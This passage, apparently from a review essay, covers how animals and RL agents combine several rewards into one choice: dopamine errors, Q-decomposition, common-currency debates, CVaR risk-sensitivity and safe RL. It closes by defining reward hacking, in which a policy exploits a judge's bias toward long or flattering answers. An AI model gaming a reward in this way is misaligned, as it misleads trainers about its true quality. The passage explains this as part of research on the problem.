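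Wärnberg and Kumar call their model speculative and highly idealized. It requires learning in the connections beyond the striatum, for which they say direct evidence is scarce. It also requires dopamine to change as fast as the movement, unless the receiving connections can filter out the slow part of the signal. The model assumes the dopamine neurons already have the four errors and doesn't explain how the brain would compute them. These are errors in movement, so even if the mechanism exists, it would show that dopamine can deliver a vector, but not that animals have a vector reward.

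One proposed test would use two light-sensitive proteins with opposite effects. During a movement task, experimenters would use patterned light of two colours to excite some dopamine terminals and inhibit others, while keeping total dopamine the same. The animal should learn normally if the striatum uses only the total, and less well if it uses the separate signals.

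## Where many evaluations become one choice

A mouse may predict water, food and threat separately, and its dopamine neurons may signal separate prediction errors, but it can enter only one port at a time. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) describes this as the problem of meeting many conflicting demands with a single body. A household robot has the same problem when it needs to recharge, cool down and do the housework. The evaluations have to become one choice somewhere between sensing and acting, and where this happens affects what the system chooses.

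### Why a choice seems to need one number

Byrnes gave two reasons for a scalar in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, a 2021 post about controlling future AI systems. One is that a brain has to decide which of several possible thoughts or plans is better. To choose between a plan that offers more water and one that offers less danger, it needs to measure water and danger on the same scale.

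The other reason is that the system also has to learn which plans to come up with, because there are far too many to compare them all. The likelihood that a plan comes to mind is a single number, and Byrnes concludes that the training signal that raises or lowers it must be a single number too. He points to AlphaZero, where one output of the network evaluates positions and another proposes moves.

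Comparing plans requires only a ranking. A rule that always puts safety first and uses speed to break ties ranks every plan without adding anything up. When a reader raised this point, Byrnes replied that he knew of no practical scheme fundamentally different from a scalar. One difficulty is that votes can go in a circle. Suppose the water predictor ranks three places A, B, C, the food predictor ranks them B, C, A, and the threat predictor ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so the vote has no winner. Adding up scores avoids this problem because totals can always be put in order.

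The argument from training is weaker. Each plan has one likelihood, but different signals could adjust different parts of the network that produces the plan. Liebana and colleagues' mice seemed to learn from partial errors that never merged into a total, and Wärnberg and Kumar's simulated striatum learned from four errors at once. But the mice worked for one reward, and the simulated errors concerned movement, so neither case shows a policy learning from several rewards without combining them.

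### Four places to combine

A designer, or evolution, could combine the mouse's evaluations in at least four places:

- In the reward, before learning: each sip, bite or scare gives the mouse one number, and it learns one value function.
- Across learned values: the mouse predicts water, food and threat separately, then adds the predictions for each port.
- In a contest between actions: different signals push for or against each movement, and the movement with the most support wins.
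- Between whole policies: the mouse has one policy for drinking and another for eating, and one of them takes control.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews, usually combines in the reward. The body has a target level for each need, and the animal's drive D measures how far it is from all the targets together. In one common version,

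D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + …)

where dᵢ is the distance from target i. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces D. If a mouse is 4 units short of water and 2 short of food, its drive is √(256 + 16) = 16.5. A unit of water lowers this to 9.8, for a reward of 6.6. A unit of food lowers it only to 16.0, for a reward of 0.5, so the mouse should look for water first.

An ordinary learner can use this reward without modification, but if the formula changes, the learner has to relearn its values, like the mouse that stored only totals. Trainers of language models accept the same trade-off when they add several scores into one reward.

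### Adding learned values

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combined the evaluations one step later. They built an agent out of subagents, each with its own reward and learning process. For every available action, each subagent reports a Q-value, its estimate of the total reward it will receive if the agent takes that action. A central arbitrator adds up the Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest sum.

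Having each subagent report a value for every action is better than having it recommend a single action. Suppose place A offers 10 units of water, place B offers 10 units of food, and place C offers 7 of each. A water subagent would recommend A and a food subagent would recommend B. Neither would recommend C, which has the highest total.

Separate subagents can also leave out information that is irrelevant to their own tasks. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) uses a game in which a character called Pac-Boy collects fruit in a maze while avoiding two ghosts. The maze has 76 positions and up to 75 fruits, which gives about 10²⁸ possible situations. A subagent responsible for one fruit needs only Pac-Boy's position and whether that fruit is still there, which gives 152 possible situations.

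Laroche and colleagues also tested whether separate values are easier to learn, using a small grid with five fruits. They trained networks on 1,000 examples of correct values and had them choose moves. With so few examples, networks trained on the simpler sum of separate values played better than networks trained on the ordinary value of the whole task, even though the ordinary value leads to better play in theory. Networks that learned the separate parts improved faster still.

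### When every subagent expects to be in charge

Russell and Zimdars found that adding the subagents' Q-values gives the best overall policy if the subagents learn with Sarsa, but not if they learn with Q-learning. With Sarsa, each subagent learns from the action that the whole agent takes next, whereas with Q-learning it assumes that the next action will be the best one for its own reward.

For example, suppose a mouse can turn left into a room with 10 units of water at one end and 10 units of food at the other, but as soon as it reaches one, a door shuts off the other. If it turns right, it gets 7 units of each. With Q-learning, each subagent values the left turn at 10, because the water subagent would go to the water and the food subagent would go to the food. The sum is 20, against 14 for the right turn, so the mouse goes left and gets only 10. With Sarsa, the food subagent would learn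 that the mouse goes to the water and would value the left turn at 0.

Laroche and colleagues attribute the error to the order of two operations. Q-learning finds the value of each subagent's best next action and then adds those values, but the agent can take only one action, so it should use the largest summed value of any single action. The sum of the separate maximums is at least as large as the maximum of the sums, and larger whenever the subagents disagree about what to do next. Mahajan and Seymour (2025) give an example with two kinds of juice in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*. The correct values of going left and right are 3.5 and 4.5, but the separately learned values add up to 5 for both, so the agent chooses at random.

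In some situations the agent never moves. Suppose water and food, worth 10 each, are one step away in opposite directions, reaching either one ends the trip, and γ is 0.9. Each subagent's estimate assumes that if the agent waits, it will go to that subagent's goal on the next step, so each values waiting at 9. Waiting therefore scores 18 and moving to either goal scores 10, so the agent waits forever. Laroche and colleagues call such a situation an attractor. Breaking ties at random wouldn't help, because waiting scores higher than either goal.

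With γ = 0.9, Pac-Boy went straight to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4, it played almost perfectly, because waiting is less attractive when future rewards are discounted more heavily. But a fruit ten steps away is then worth only 0.0001, and when the researchers added noise to the rewards, Pac-Boy could not reliably detect distant fruit.

Laroche and colleagues' remedy is for each subagent to predict its own reward assuming that the whole agent will keep making the choices. This method played almost perfectly at γ = 0.9 and tolerated much more noise. They prove that it leads to the best policy if every subagent sees the whole situation, but that condition loses the reduction from 10²⁸ states to 152. The proof doesn't hold with partial information, although the method converged in every experiment.

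Learning from what the whole agent does has its own drawback when needs change. Mahajan and Seymour simulated an agent whose priority switched between the two juices. While it pursued one juice, it learned from behaviour that was bad for getting the other, so its value for the other juice became inaccurate. They consider this a weakness of Reward Bases, where the need weights can change at any time.

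Mahajan and Seymour propose that dopamine supports learning with a small penalty for departing from a default way of behaving. The value of a state is then

V(s) = τ log E[exp(Q/τ)]

where the average E runs over the actions of the default policy and τ sets the size of the penalty. If two actions are worth 10 and 0 and the default chooses them equally often, V is 9.3 for τ = 1 and 6.2 for τ = 10. It lies between the best action and the average action, so it is a soft version of the maximum. If the agent also combines its separate rewards with a soft maximum, the combined values are exactly right for the combined reward.

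The soft maximum of two rewards differs from their sum, however. With a small τ, a place with 10 units of water and 10 of food scores only slightly higher than one with just the water. Mahajan and Seymour report that plain addition also worked better in their framework than in ordinary Q-learning. Their penalty is an action prediction error, which would connect the threat and action signals found in the tail of the striatum. So far the evidence for the proposal comes from simulations.

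### Agents with several selves

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared two agents, one that combines rewards and one that combines values. Each had to keep four bodily levels close to 5 as they slowly fell, in a small grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. The first agent was a single network that learned from the drive formula above. The second had four networks, one per need, and added their Q-values. The two agents had about the same number of adjustable parameters.

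The single network needed a long period of random actions at the start to do well, while the modular agent did as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one module determines the action, it leads the agent to places the other modules would not have led it, so they explore as a by-product. The modular agent also learned faster. Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one of the levels at 20, which neither agent had experienced. The single network lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them under control.

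A later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar benefits in several environments and adds that modular agents coped well as the number of needs grew. The 2022 agent adds the Q-values of its modules, although *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* describes the modules as competing to select the action. The modules learn by Q-learning, and Russell and Zimdars found that adding Q-values learned this way is suboptimal.

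There are two reasons to doubt that where the evaluations are combined explains the whole difference. First, the experiments used γ = 0.5, which suited the single network best, and a short horizon also limits the harm from subagents that each expect to be in charge. Second, the two agents had different rewards. A module's drive is d², so when a mouse is 2 units short of food, eating one unit earns a reward of 4 − 1 = 3. The single network would earn the same if its other levels were on target. But once one level is stuck 15 units above its target, the reward falls to √(15⁴ + 2⁴) − √(15⁴ + 1⁴), or about 0.03, so the stuck level nearly erased the reward for correcting any other level. A single network that learned from the sum of the d² terms would still have earned 3 and would have been a fairer comparison.

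### Contests between actions and between policies

In models of the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, evaluations are combined separately for each action. D1 cells promote an action, D2 cells suppress it, and the action's chance of being chosen depends on the difference between these two effects. A threat could make a left turn less likely by exciting the D2 cells for that turn, without any cell representing the overall value of the situation.

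*Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual version of this model makes punished actions more likely. In that version, the active cells during a left turn are the D1 cells that promote it and the D2 cells that suppress a right turn. If the turn ends badly, dopamine falls, which strengthens the inputs to the active D2 cells. These cells then suppress the right turn more strongly next time, making the left turn more likely. In simulations, the model learned from rewards for correct choices but not from punishments for wrong ones.

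In the proposed solution, the brain sends a copy of the chosen action back to the striatum, where it excites both the D1 and the D2 cells for that action. Suppose the D1 cells for the left turn fire at 3 and the D2 cells at 1. If the copy adds 2 to each, the difference is still 2, so the choice doesn't change, but the sum rises from 4 to 8. The sum determines how much the cells learn, and the punishment now strengthens suppression of the left turn. Recordings during spontaneous behaviour support the prediction that cells promoting and suppressing the same action are active together.

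A system can also choose between complete policies. *Cooperative and Competitive Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* describes an agent with several learning modules, in which the module that predicts the most reward is the most likely to take control. A complex module learned faster when a simple one could act in its place early on. According to the paper, the agent may choose the worst module if every reward is zero or negative and all predictions start at zero, because an untrained module still predicts zero and so ranks above one that has learned to predict −3. The modules all pursued the same reward, but this problem would also apply to modules with different rewards.

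Choosing between policies also rules out compromises such as place C, unless one of the policies happens to go there. Byrnes estimates that giving a network 20 value outputs instead of one would add a few per cent to the resources it needs, but that learning a separate policy for each reward would multiply them several times. He therefore favours separate values with a single policy trained on the total error.

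### Averaging before or after combining

A sum with fixed weights gives the same result whether it is computed before or after averaging over possible outcomes, but other rules, such as taking the lowest score, may not. Suppose a mouse can choose between a coin flip that yields (10, 0) or (0, 10), where the numbers are units of water and food, and a certain (4, 4). If the mouse takes the lowest score in each outcome and then averages, the coin flip is worth 0 and it chooses the certain option. If it averages first, the coin flip becomes (5, 5), which is worth 5, and it chooses the coin flip.

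| | Coin flip | Certain (4, 4) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first, then take the minimum | minimum of (5, 5) = 5 | 4 | Coin flip |
| Take the minimum first, then average | average of 0 and 0 = 0 | 4 | Certain (4, 4) |

As with the self-driving car that alternated between fast and slow trips, averaging first makes sense only if the choice recurs and the mouse can store both water and food. A mouse that needs both tonight should take the minimum first.

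Where a system combines its evaluations therefore partly determines which goal it pursues. Learned values are already averages, so a system that takes their minimum has averaged first. Byrnes suggests taking the minimum as a possible safety rule, under which an AI would act only if the action scored well on every component of its reward. The coin flip would pass this rule because its averages are (5, 5), even though every possible outcome scores zero on one component.

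Taking the minimum of the rewards at each moment causes a different problem. If the mouse drinks 10 units in the morning and eats 10 in the evening, the minimum is zero both times, and the mouse learns that the day was worthless. To take the minimum of the day's totals instead, the reward would have to depend on what the mouse ate and drank earlier.

A person's choices can reveal whether the order of averaging and combining matters to them. A coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) has the same average, (5, 5), as one between (10, 10) and (0, 0), so anyone who adds the amounts, or who averages before combining them, should be indifferent. Someone who prefers one of the flips cares about which amounts come together. Talmi and Pine (2012), in *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, discuss this condition, called additive independence, and warn that adding attributes is valid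 only when it holds. Their illustration, that people prefer a large sandwich for $2 to a small one for $4, is less convincing because someone who simply subtracts the price from the pleasure would have the same preference.

### How costs change benefits

Talmi and Pine's main subject is how people weigh a reward against a cost such as pain. In the dominant model, the brain subtracts one from the other. In interactive models, the cost also changes how much the reward matters. For a reward r and a cost c, three of the possibilities are:

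| Model | Value | One more unit of reward when c = 5 | Value when r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | r − c | Adds 1 | −c |
| Hyperbolic | r/(1 + kc) | Adds 0.5 if k = 0.2 | 0, whatever the cost |
| Bilinear | r − c − 0.06rc | Adds 0.7 | −c |

Talmi and Pine recommend two tests, which the table also suggests. One is to offer people only painful options, with no rewards. The hyperbolic model implies that they would be indifferent between mild and severe pain, which seems wrong as a general account. The other is to check whether people become less sensitive to the size of a reward when it comes with pain. If they do, the brain cannot just add a pain prediction to a reward prediction. Talmi and Pine criticize most studies for fitting one model without comparing it with others.

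They treat delay and risk differently from pain because neither is bad by itself. A delay makes a reward less attractive, but people may be glad to delay a punishment. In their terms, delay and risk scale an outcome's value, whereas a true cost can make an otherwise neutral outcome unpleasant.

### Looking for a common currency

Many neuroscientists think the brain puts different goods on one scale, a "common currency", before it chooses. Much of the evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* reports that neurons there encode the subjective value of the goods an animal is offered and of the one it chooses. These neurons combine several properties of a good, and variation in their activity correlates with variation in the animal's choices.

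In *Single caudate neurons encode temporally discounted value for formulating motivation for action*, Hori, Mimura and colleagues (2021) looked for such a signal in the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum. Monkeys saw one of six pictures, each paired with a small or large reward and a delay of 0, 3.3 or 6.9 seconds, and had to release a bar at the right moment. They made more mistakes when the reward was small or delayed, and the researchers used these mistakes to estimate how much the monkeys valued each reward.

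Of 150 neurons, 100 responded to the pictures, and 27 of those tracked the estimated value. Only three responded to size alone and four to delay alone. Inactivating the region disrupted the way the monkeys normally combined size and delay, but they still responded normally to different sizes when there was no delay. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the region matters specifically for combining the two.

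But the combination did not seem to include thirst. As the monkeys drank their fill, they made more mistakes, while the activity of the value neurons did not change. Hori and colleagues estimate that the reward lost between 16% and 33% of its value during a recording, a fairly small change to detect in single neurons. However, inactivating the region also left the effect of thirst on behaviour intact, which agrees with the recordings. Reward size and delay seem to merge in this part of the caudate, and thirst seems to enter elsewhere, so the brain may not have a single place where everything becomes one number.

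### The case against stored values

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain represents value at all. They accept that the activity of many neurons varies with subjective value, but deny this shows that any neurons exist to encode it. In an earlier version of their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does economic value reside in the brain?* (2020), they argue that the economic concept of value itself limits what researchers can learn about its basis in the brain. Economists infer values from choices. If a monkey consistently picks juice over water, an economist can describe it as valuing juice more, whatever brain process produced the choice. Anything that makes the monkey more likely to choose juice, including attention, arousal or preparation to move, will then correlate with the value inferred for juice.

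An animal could instead learn directly which actions to take. Some algorithms that train language models do this, adjusting the policy without a value function. They still need a scalar reward to distinguish better answers from worse ones. So if Hayden and Niv are right, the brain doesn't use learned values when it makes a choice, but it could still have a scalar reward.

Hayden has also proposed that the choice might happen in the prefrontal cortex. Fine and Hayden (2021), in *The whole prefrontal cortex is premotor cortex*, describe this region as a hierarchy that strengthens or weakens possible plans of action, from general goals down to particular movements. In this account, actions compete at many levels, and the competition could weigh water against danger without any neuron encoding the value of either.

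Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) object more specifically, in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between options whose values they have directly experienced. If all values had to converge there before a choice, damage to the region should disrupt these choices too. The region might still matter when animals have to work out values they have never experienced, or it might help them learn.

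The neurons that Hori and colleagues recorded could either encode value or strengthen an action. Of the 22 value neurons they could test, 17 behaved differently when the monkey then made a mistake, as they should if they signal how strongly the monkey is about to act. In this task, value and readiness to act rise together, because the monkey always has to act to get the reward. An experimenter could separate them by having the monkey release the bar to refuse a reward and keep still to accept it. Neurons that encode value should still fire most for the large, immediate reward, while neurons that strengthen an action should fire most for the rewards the monkey is about to turn down.

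## Does predicting the whole distribution help with risky choices?

The distributional Atari agents used the distribution only to learn. An agent meant to avoid disasters can also use it to choose actions. The most common way is to rank them by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of possible outcomes.

Suppose one port gives 0 or 10 units of water with equal chance, and another always gives 4. The first port has the higher average, 5 against 4. But the worst quarter of visits to it all give nothing, so its CVaR at α = 0.25 is 0, against 4 for the second port. A mouse that chooses by CVaR at this level picks the second port.

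The fraction α sets how cautious the mouse is. The worst three quarters of the gamble's visits contain two payoffs of 0 for each payoff of 10, so they average 3.3, which is still below 4. The mouse prefers the gamble only if α is above 5/6. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) explains that CVaR equals the ordinary average when α is 1 and approaches the worst possible outcome as α approaches 0.

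An older approach subtracts a penalty for variance from the average reward, but Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, point out that this penalizes good and bad uncertainty equally. For example, a port that gives 4 or 14 units with equal probability has an average of 9 and a variance of 25. With a penalty of a quarter of the variance, it scores 2.75, so the mouse would choose a sure 4 over a port that never gives less than 4. CVaR never ranks this port below the sure one.

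Learned quantiles give the CVaR directly. If a mouse has eight predictors for evenly spaced quantiles, they settle at 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 and 10 for the gamble. The average of the lowest two is the CVaR for the worst quarter, and the average of all eight is the ordinary value.

A mouse can be cautious without predicting the whole distribution, however. A single pessimistic predictor with τ = 0.2 values the gamble at 2 and the sure port at 4, so the mouse still picks the sure port. But if the mouse suddenly needs 10 units to survive, eight quantiles let it immediately base its choice on the top two, whereas with one pessimistic predictor it would have to learn a new value.

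### Good and bad surprises

Niv, Edlund and colleagues (2012), in *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain*, tested whether people's attitudes to risk come from unequal learning. *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?* describes the experiment, in which 16 people learned by trial and error how much each of five pictures paid. Two paid nothing, one paid 20 cents, one paid 40 cents, and one paid either nothing or 40 cents with equal chance. On some trials, people had to choose a particular picture, so they kept learning about pictures they disliked.

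The risky picture and the 20-cent picture pay the same on average. But a person who learns twice as fast from bad surprises as from good ones will value the risky picture at about 13 cents, a third of 40 cents, and avoid it. According to Mahajan and Seymour, a model with two learning rates fitted people's choices better than the standard model or one in which each extra cent matters less than the last. More risk-averse people also had higher learning rates for bad surprises relative to good ones.

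That correlation is partly built into the analysis, because the researchers estimated the learning rates from the choices. The brain scans are more independent evidence. Niv and colleagues extracted the learned values of the pictures from prediction errors in the nucleus accumbens, and those values agreed closely with people's behaviour.

*DYT1 dystonia increases risk taking in humans* applied the same model to an inherited movement disorder. It hypothesized that people with the disorder take more risks because they learn a lot from good surprises and little from bad ones. The model multiplies the learning rate by 1 + κ for good surprises and by 1 − κ for bad ones. A picture that pays nothing or 40 cents with equal probability then has a value of 20 × (1 + κ) cents, so any κ above zero makes it more attractive than a sure 20 cents.

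The direction of the asymmetry varies across studies. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* notes that several recent studies found that people and some animals give more weight to good surprises, while other research finds that bad experiences lead to faster learning and longer memories. Unequal learning rates are also not the only possible cause of risk preferences, since the model in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* produces both cautious and risk-seeking behaviour without them.

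Surprises may also change people's willingness to gamble. In *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking*, Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021) used a theory of the basal ganglia to predict that good surprises make people seek risk and bad ones make them avoid it. They reported behavioural evidence for this. If the shift is immediate, one stored value for each option can't explain it, and the brain would also need some record of how much each option's rewards vary.

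### How cautious are people?

Gagne and Dayan reanalysed the choices of 792 people in an online two-step task. On each of 200 trials, participants chose one of two pictures, which led to one of two further screens with a 70% or 30% chance. They then chose between two more pictures, with a chance of winning that drifted over time. A model based on CVaR fitted better than one based on averages for 40.2% of participants, many of whom had an α below 0.2. The average improvement in fit across all participants was small.

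In this kind of task, risk aversion can look like slow learning or a preference for repeating choices if a researcher ignores risk. Gagne and Dayan simulated a person who keeps choosing option A until it stops paying. With α = 1, meaning no risk aversion, the simulated person switched to option B on the tenth trial. With three lower values of α, which made the person more risk-averse, the switch came one, two and three trials later because the person knew less about B.

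Mahajan and Seymour describe Shen and Dayan's similar model of mice. Some mice approach an unfamiliar object boldly and others timidly, and the model reproduces this range by varying α and the mouse's initial beliefs about the danger.

These models describe choices but don't show how the brain makes them. Gagne and Dayan say they did not examine how people might compute CVaR. Mahajan and Seymour call it "plausible" that the brain uses its distributional code for this purpose, but cite no direct test.

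No study has shown that an animal chooses between risky options by reading out a full distribution of rewards. Lowet and colleagues found a code for variance in the striatum, but their mice did not choose between the fixed and variable odours. Jan Drugowitsch, a member of the team, said that researchers still need to confirm the results in humans and adapt them to the complexity of human decisions, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals How the Brain Gauges Risk and Reward in Decision-Making* (2025).

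The brain could also track risk with just one extra number. *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error* (Kim, Hellrung and colleagues, 2025) measured responses in 41 people who rated cues and outcomes. It found signals for errors in predicted risk in the anterior insula, a region folded inside the cortex. In the simplest version, the brain learns how large its errors in predicting reward usually are. An unusually large error raises the estimate of risk, whether the outcome was better or worse than expected.

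A choice experiment could separate these possibilities. One port could give 0 units on a fifth of visits and 5 on the rest, and another could give 8 on a fifth of visits and 3 on the rest. Both have an average of 4 and a variance of 4, but the worst fifth of visits average 0 at the first port and 3 at the second. A mouse that tracks only average and variance should have no preference, while one that uses the lower tail should prefer the second port. A mouse with a single pessimistic predictor would also prefer the second port, so the researchers would need to change the mouse's needs and see whether its preference changed before it visited either port again.

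### Depression and the loss of optimistic neurons

In *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (2025), Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues propose that depression silences optimistic dopamine neurons. Two of them were lead researchers on the 2020 study that first reported a distributional code in these neurons.

They start from experiments by Anthony Grace and others, in which long periods of mild stress silenced more of a rodent's dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area but didn't much change the neurons that stayed active. If the silent neurons were a random sample, the animals should learn less from both good and bad surprises. But people with depression often learn less from good outcomes and about as much as usual, or more, from bad ones. Losing mainly optimistic neurons would explain this.

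Losing optimistic predictors would also explain caution. If a mouse has three predictors that value the gamble between 0 and 10 at 2, 5 and 8, their average is 5, so the mouse prefers the gamble to a sure 4. Without the most optimistic predictor, the average falls to 3.5 and the mouse takes the sure 4. Botvinick and colleagues' simulations without optimistic neurons produced the same kind of caution, along with lower values overall and faster learning from losses than from gains. They suggest that the lower values appear as depressed mood.

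The proposal has little direct support so far. Botvinick and colleagues present simulations but no new experimental data, and they call the selective loss of optimistic neurons the most speculative part of the theory. They acknowledge that stress experiments with other animal models have given contrasting results, and that studies of depressed people have not always found risk aversion or weaker learning from gains. The theory does not address some symptoms of depression, such as disturbed sleep.

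One testable prediction is that recordings from rodents after chronic stress should contain fewer neurons that respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones. Even if recordings confirm this, the animals might still choose by a simple average, as the mouse with three predictors does. The result would link the neural code to risky choice without showing that the brain uses the tail of a distribution.

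### Agents that limit their worst runs

Engineers can program an agent to use the tail of the distribution. In safe reinforcement learning, an agent often receives a cost for events such as collisions, and has to maximize its reward while keeping the cost below a limit. Most methods limit the average cost. A robot with a cost of 0 on nine runs out of ten and 200 on the tenth has an average cost of 20, so it satisfies a limit of 25 even though the average over its worst tenth of runs is 200.

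An early version of this approach, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), assumed that costs follow a bell curve. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that this assumption can fail when costs have several peaks or rare extremes. The robot's costs have a standard deviation of 60, so a bell curve would put the average cost of the worst tenth of outcomes at about 125 instead of 200. Later methods learn quantiles of the cost distribution without assuming its shape.

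*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) describes one such method, SL-SAC. Its cost critic, a neural network, predicts quantiles of the total future cost, and the agent averages the highest ones to get the CVaR. The agent chooses actions to maximize predicted reward minus λ times this CVaR, plus a bonus for trying varied actions. The penalty λ rises when the costs of the worst recent runs are above the limit and falls when they are below it. Because λ depends on actual costs, it still rises if the critic underestimates future costs.

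The researchers also prove that the error in the CVaR is at most δ/√ε, where ε is the fraction of worst outcomes it averages and δ is the typical error of the quantiles. This guarantee is weakest for rare disasters, which designers may worry about most. If δ is 2, the CVaR for the worst quarter of outcomes is off by at most 4, but the bound for the worst hundredth is 20.

Keswani and colleagues tested SL-SAC on ten simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25, training it five times on each. It had the lowest average cost on seven tasks, including one tie, and stayed under the limit on average in all ten. Four of the tasks show how much the results varied:

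| Task | SL-SAC reward | SL-SAC cost | Best rival under the limit: reward | Rival's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, running | 3,104 | 3.6 | 2,846 | 10.6 |
| Hopper, running | 1,293 | 12.5 | 1,040 | 15.4 |
| Car, circling | 17.7 | 8.9 | 28.4 | 11.3 |
| Point, circling | 46.7 | 19.2 | 69.6 | 4.0 |

On four tasks, SL-SAC earned more reward than any competing method that met the limit. On the other six, it earned 5% to 39% less than the best such method. In the point-circling task, it earned less reward and had a higher cost than a method that limits only average cost.

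These average costs don't show how often runs broke the limit, which matters for a method meant to prevent bad runs. The hopper's costs varied by 23.4 around their average of 12.5, which would be impossible if they all fell between 0 and 25, so the limit must have been broken at least once. In a driving simulator with random traffic and a much stricter limit of 0.1, every method exceeded the limit on average, although SL-SAC had the lowest cost.

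The comparison with rival methods can't show how much using the tail helped, because the methods also differ in other ways. Keswani and colleagues tested this by varying only the fraction ε. Agents that considered only the worst part of the distribution earned similar rewards to the agent that used the average, but had lower costs. The costs of the agent that used the average were often around or over the limit. This is better evidence that the tail itself is useful, at least in simulation.

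Limiting the tail of the cost distribution is useful only if some violations are worse than others. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) tested limits on the CVaR of per-step costs, using the simplest robot in the same set of tasks. Violations vary in size in the speed tasks, but in the navigation tasks each step costs 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. If a robot breaks the rule on 3% of steps, the worst tenth of steps has an average cost of 0.3. Limiting that cost to 0.2 is the same as limiting the average over all steps to 0.02, so the designer could have set a stricter limit on the overall average instead.

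### One step or the whole run

When a choice has several stages, the outcomes that make up the worst fraction α depend on when the agent evaluates them. In an example adapted from Gagne and Dayan, a mouse with α = 0.1 takes a path that leads to 2 units of water nine times out of ten. One time in ten, the path is flooded, and the mouse can go home with nothing or take a detour, which gives 1 unit nine times out of ten and otherwise takes away 2.

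Before the mouse sets off, the worst tenth of its possible trips are the ones with a flood. These trips average 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 with the detour and 0 without it, so the mouse plans to take the detour. But when it reaches the flood, the worst tenth of detours give −2, so it goes home. Like the hyperbolic discounter, it abandons a good plan, in this case because it applies the same α again from the flood onward.

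The mouse has two consistent alternatives. It can commit to the risk of the whole trip, which means using α = 1 at the flood, because it is already in its worst tenth. Or it can assume at every step that the worst tenth will follow. The second rule can become extremely cautious. In an extended version of the example, the agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a path with one chance in 10,000 of losing 5.

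The step-by-step rule is easier to compute. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) explains that this rule always has a best policy that depends only on the current situation, which the whole-run measure does not guarantee. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) identifies a drawback of the step-by-step rule, that caution compounds at every step. An agent using the whole-run measure may need to remember how lucky it has been so far, and some scalar rewards need a memory for the same reason.

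Many distributional agents instead apply CVaR to the remaining outcomes in each situation, like the mouse at the flood. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that these methods learn a policy that is optimal for neither measure. SL-SAC sets its penalty from whole runs, but it also applies CVaR to the remaining cost when it chooses actions.

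Gagne and Dayan can't tell from their data which rule people follow, because all three rules gave equivalent results in their two-step task. To separate the rules, they propose a game in which the player crosses a grid above a lava pit and can quit early for a small loss. With α = 0.18, a player who commits to the whole-run measure always heads for the goal. A player who reapplies α quits after slipping towards the pit, and one who follows the step-by-step rule quits at the start.

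### Chance and ignorance

A predicted distribution describes how much outcomes vary in the agent's experience, but not how much experience the agent has. Suppose a port gives a mouse 4 units on each visit, but a hawk waits there one time in 50. After 20 visits, there is a two in three chance that the mouse has not met the hawk. If it hasn't, all its quantiles will be 4, however many it learns, and so will the CVaR for any fraction, just as they would be for a safe port.

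By contrast, the spread in Gagne and Dayan's model of people represents doubt about how likely an option is to give a reward, and this doubt grows while a person leaves the option untried. The caution they found may therefore be a dislike of unfamiliar options more than a dislike of chance. Doubt and chance call for different behaviour because only doubt shrinks with experience.

Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal that doubt. SL-SAC has an ensemble as well as quantiles, but the ensemble predicts only reward. SL-SAC's single cost critic also predicts quantiles, which became unstable when Keswani and colleagues trained it with the random noise that keeps the ensemble's members different. The ensemble can therefore reveal doubt about an action's reward, but not about how much harm the action might do.

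## Does averaging several reward models stop a policy exploiting their errors?

A policy learns to write whatever its reward model scores highly, including responses scored highly by mistake. Trainers therefore sometimes use an ensemble of reward models, hoping that a response exploiting an error in one will score badly with the others.

### How a policy finds the errors

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the score that a language model gives when it acts as a judge into three parts:

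score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers systematic errors, such as scoring long or flattering answers too highly. Reward hacking occurs when training raises this term while true quality stays the same or falls.

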